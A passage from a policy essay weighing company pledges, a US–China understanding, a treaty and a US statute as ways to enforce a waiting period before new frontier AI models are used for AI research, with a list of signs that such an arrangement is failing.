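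A company that broke the rule would also gain fairly little. If it used a new model 60 days early, it would save less than 60 days, since it could have worked with the old one in the meantime. By the condition on detection lag, a rule with a small reward for cheating needs less monitoring than a halt does. The wait is easier to keep than a halt partly because it restricts companies less.

#### The comparison

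The entries that begin with "Judgement" are estimates based on the cases in earlier sections.

| | Company pledge | Written US–China understanding | Treaty duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | One company for its own wait; all the leading developers for a common one | Both governments, which must then get their companies to comply | At least every state with a frontier developer, usually with its legislature |
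| Likely delay | None for one company. Judgement: 3 to 12 months for a common wait | Judgement: 6 months to 2 years | Judgement: 2 to 5 years |
| How others would see a breach | Usage logs, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers | Judgement: mainly through spying and defectors, unless each side admits the other's auditors | Inspectors with a right to examine logs |
| Who controls the evidence | The company | Each government and its companies | Judgement: inspectors and the inspected state share control |
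| Who takes part in the decision | The company can decide alone | Two governments | The negotiating governments and their legislatures; others only if invited |
| How a party leaves | It changes its policy | It announces that it is leaving, or simply stops complying | It gives formal notice, perhaps of three months or more |

A pledge can begin at once, but it binds only the company that makes it. If Anthropic released a new model on day ten, a rival could use it for research before Anthropic did. A law could instead apply the wait to everyone who uses the model. Häggström thinks a company that fears it may destroy the world should wait longer whether or not its competitors do. Few companies are likely to accept that, and a promise among competitors to wait 60 days would raise the antitrust problem again.

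The pledge is also hard to check because a breach of a 14-day wait could be over long before evaluators published a report on it. Evaluators would need continuous access to records of which model worked on which task. They would also have to decide what counts as improving future models. For example, a new model that repairs a monitoring system is doing safety work, but the repair may also let researchers run larger experiments.

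The US–China understanding has a worse problem: neither country could tell whether the other was waiting unless each let the other's auditors into its companies. Satellites and chip counts show little about a breach, because the same chips can run the new model for customers or for research. China might also refuse a rule that American companies designed while they were ahead, although the wait would still let it train and sell models.

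A treaty could give inspectors the access they need, but negotiators would have to write its withdrawal clause carefully. Suppose the treaty requires a 90-day wait between training a model and using it, but lets a party leave on 30 days' notice. A party could give notice on the day it finishes training a model and start using that model 60 days early. It would gain nothing by doing this if the notice period were at least as long as the wait and the party had to keep complying until the notice expired. When the agency lengthens the wait, the notice period should grow with it.

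#### Where a statute fits

Amodei proposed the wait for American legislation. Both international forms would probably depend on such a law, because the US government needs a way to compel its own companies. He wants federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*), but President Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.

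A statute would reduce the United States' lead over China. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would erase roughly 30 to 80 per cent of that lead. The loss would be smaller if Chinese progress depends on copying American models. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States could not manage without China.

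In our judgement, the best order for this proposal is to use company pledges now to develop logging standards, then pass a statute requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, and meanwhile offer China a written understanding with reciprocal auditors. Diplomats could draft the treaty text at the same time. A wait much longer than 90 days should depend on China doing the same.

### Signs that an arrangement is failing

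People outside an agreement can often see trouble before anyone proves a breach. They could look for these signs:

- A deadline passes and nobody with responsibility names the parties that missed it.
- Developers stop announcing major new models and describe each one as a small update, so that no model has "significantly greater capabilities" and the wait never starts.
- The share of computing that a company labels as safety research jumps whenever a wait begins.
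- Evaluators report more refusals or redactions, publish later than planned, or leave without a successor.
- Journalists or victims reveal most incidents before the responsible company or government reports them.
- A party adds a clause like OpenAI's that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival lacks them. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has one too.
- A party prepares to leave, as the Soviet Union did before September 1961. In AI, it might stockpile chips with no declared purpose or generate training data in advance for use the day a restriction ends.
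- Independent tests show capabilities rising as fast as before, although every party reports full compliance. Either someone is cheating or the rule restricts the wrong activity.
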